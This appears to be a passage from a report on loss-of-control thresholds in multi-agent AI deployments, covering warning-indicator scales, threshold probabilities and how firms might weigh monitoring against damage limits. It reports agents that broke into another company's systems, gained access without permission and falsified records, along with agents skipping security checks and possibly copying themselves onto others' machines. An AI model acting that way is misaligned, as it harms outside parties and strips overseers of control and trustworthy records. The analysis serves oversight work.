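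The July incident is even harder to place on the scale. It began in a controlled evaluation, and level 1 covers behaviour seen only in research or evaluations. But the agents broke into another company's working systems, acquired access without permission and falsified records. A scale based partly on where behaviour occurs can underrate an incident that begins in a test and spreads outside it.

The list also covers coordination between AI systems only under manipulation and deception, and its other indicators describe what one system does. Two pricing programs that drive up a book's price, or agents that skip a security check because they copy one another, might trigger none of the seven indicators. A list for groups could include the number of agents using unapproved channels, how quickly a group recovers from a small disturbance, and the share of planted errors that reviewers catch.

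The institute acknowledges three limits of any such list. Loss of control may happen in a way nobody has thought of. By the time the signs reach level 4, the systems may already be in wide use. And AI systems may act too quickly for people to contain a problem after detecting it.

### What should a firm do if it doesn't know the limit?

Suppose a firm runs 100 agents safely and believes that a threshold lies somewhere between 100 and 1,000, with every number equally likely. Adding 100 agents has an 11% chance of crossing it. If the firm reaches 500 without trouble, adding another 100 has a 20% chance, because the threshold must be among the 500 numbers that remain. The firm's safe record rules out the lower thresholds but does not make the next step safer.

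Doubting that the threshold exists does not help much either. If the firm starts with even odds that there is no threshold in this range, the chance of crossing one with the next 100 agents still rises, from 5.6% at the start to 7.1% at 500 agents. The estimated risk could fall as the firm expands if the firm held a different belief about where the threshold lies, but to rely on that estimate it would need evidence for the belief as well as a good record.

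People who think thresholds are measurable would advise the firm to collect that evidence before it expands. The firm could use an isolated copy of the group, because the test itself could push the live group past its threshold. It could add two stubborn agents to the copy for an hour, then time how long the others take to return to normal after those two leave. It could repeat the test at 150 and 200 agents, and stop expanding if recovery slowed sharply.

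Those who expect no warning would spend more of the budget on limiting the damage. Suppose crossing the threshold would cost a firm $10 million. A monitor that lets the firm prevent 30% of crossings would save an average of $3 million per crossing. Preparations that halve the damage, such as limited permissions and a working fallback, would save $5 million and work without a warning. Doing both would save $6.5 million. On these numbers, the preparations should come first, and the monitor is still worth buying if it costs less than the extra $1.5 million it saves.

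People who see control as a matter of degree would have the firm track how well oversight works and respond in proportion. But staff may get used to each small decline and never act. The firm could avoid this by deciding in advance to stop adding agents if reviewers catch fewer than 80% of planted errors, and to remove some agents if reviewers catch fewer than 70%. People choose these limits, as they choose the capability thresholds in company policies, but these limits are based on a direct measure of control.

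The advice conflicts most when nothing seems to be wrong. A year without warning signals would reassure a firm that trusts the signals, but should hardly affect one that expects a sudden failure. Which mistake would be worse depends on whether the firm could undo crossing the threshold. A firm that overloads its reviewers can remove some agents and let the reviewers catch up, so finding the limit by trial and error may be acceptable. It can't use trial and error with agents that might copy themselves onto other people's machines, because by the time it found the limit, it might no longer be able to remove them.
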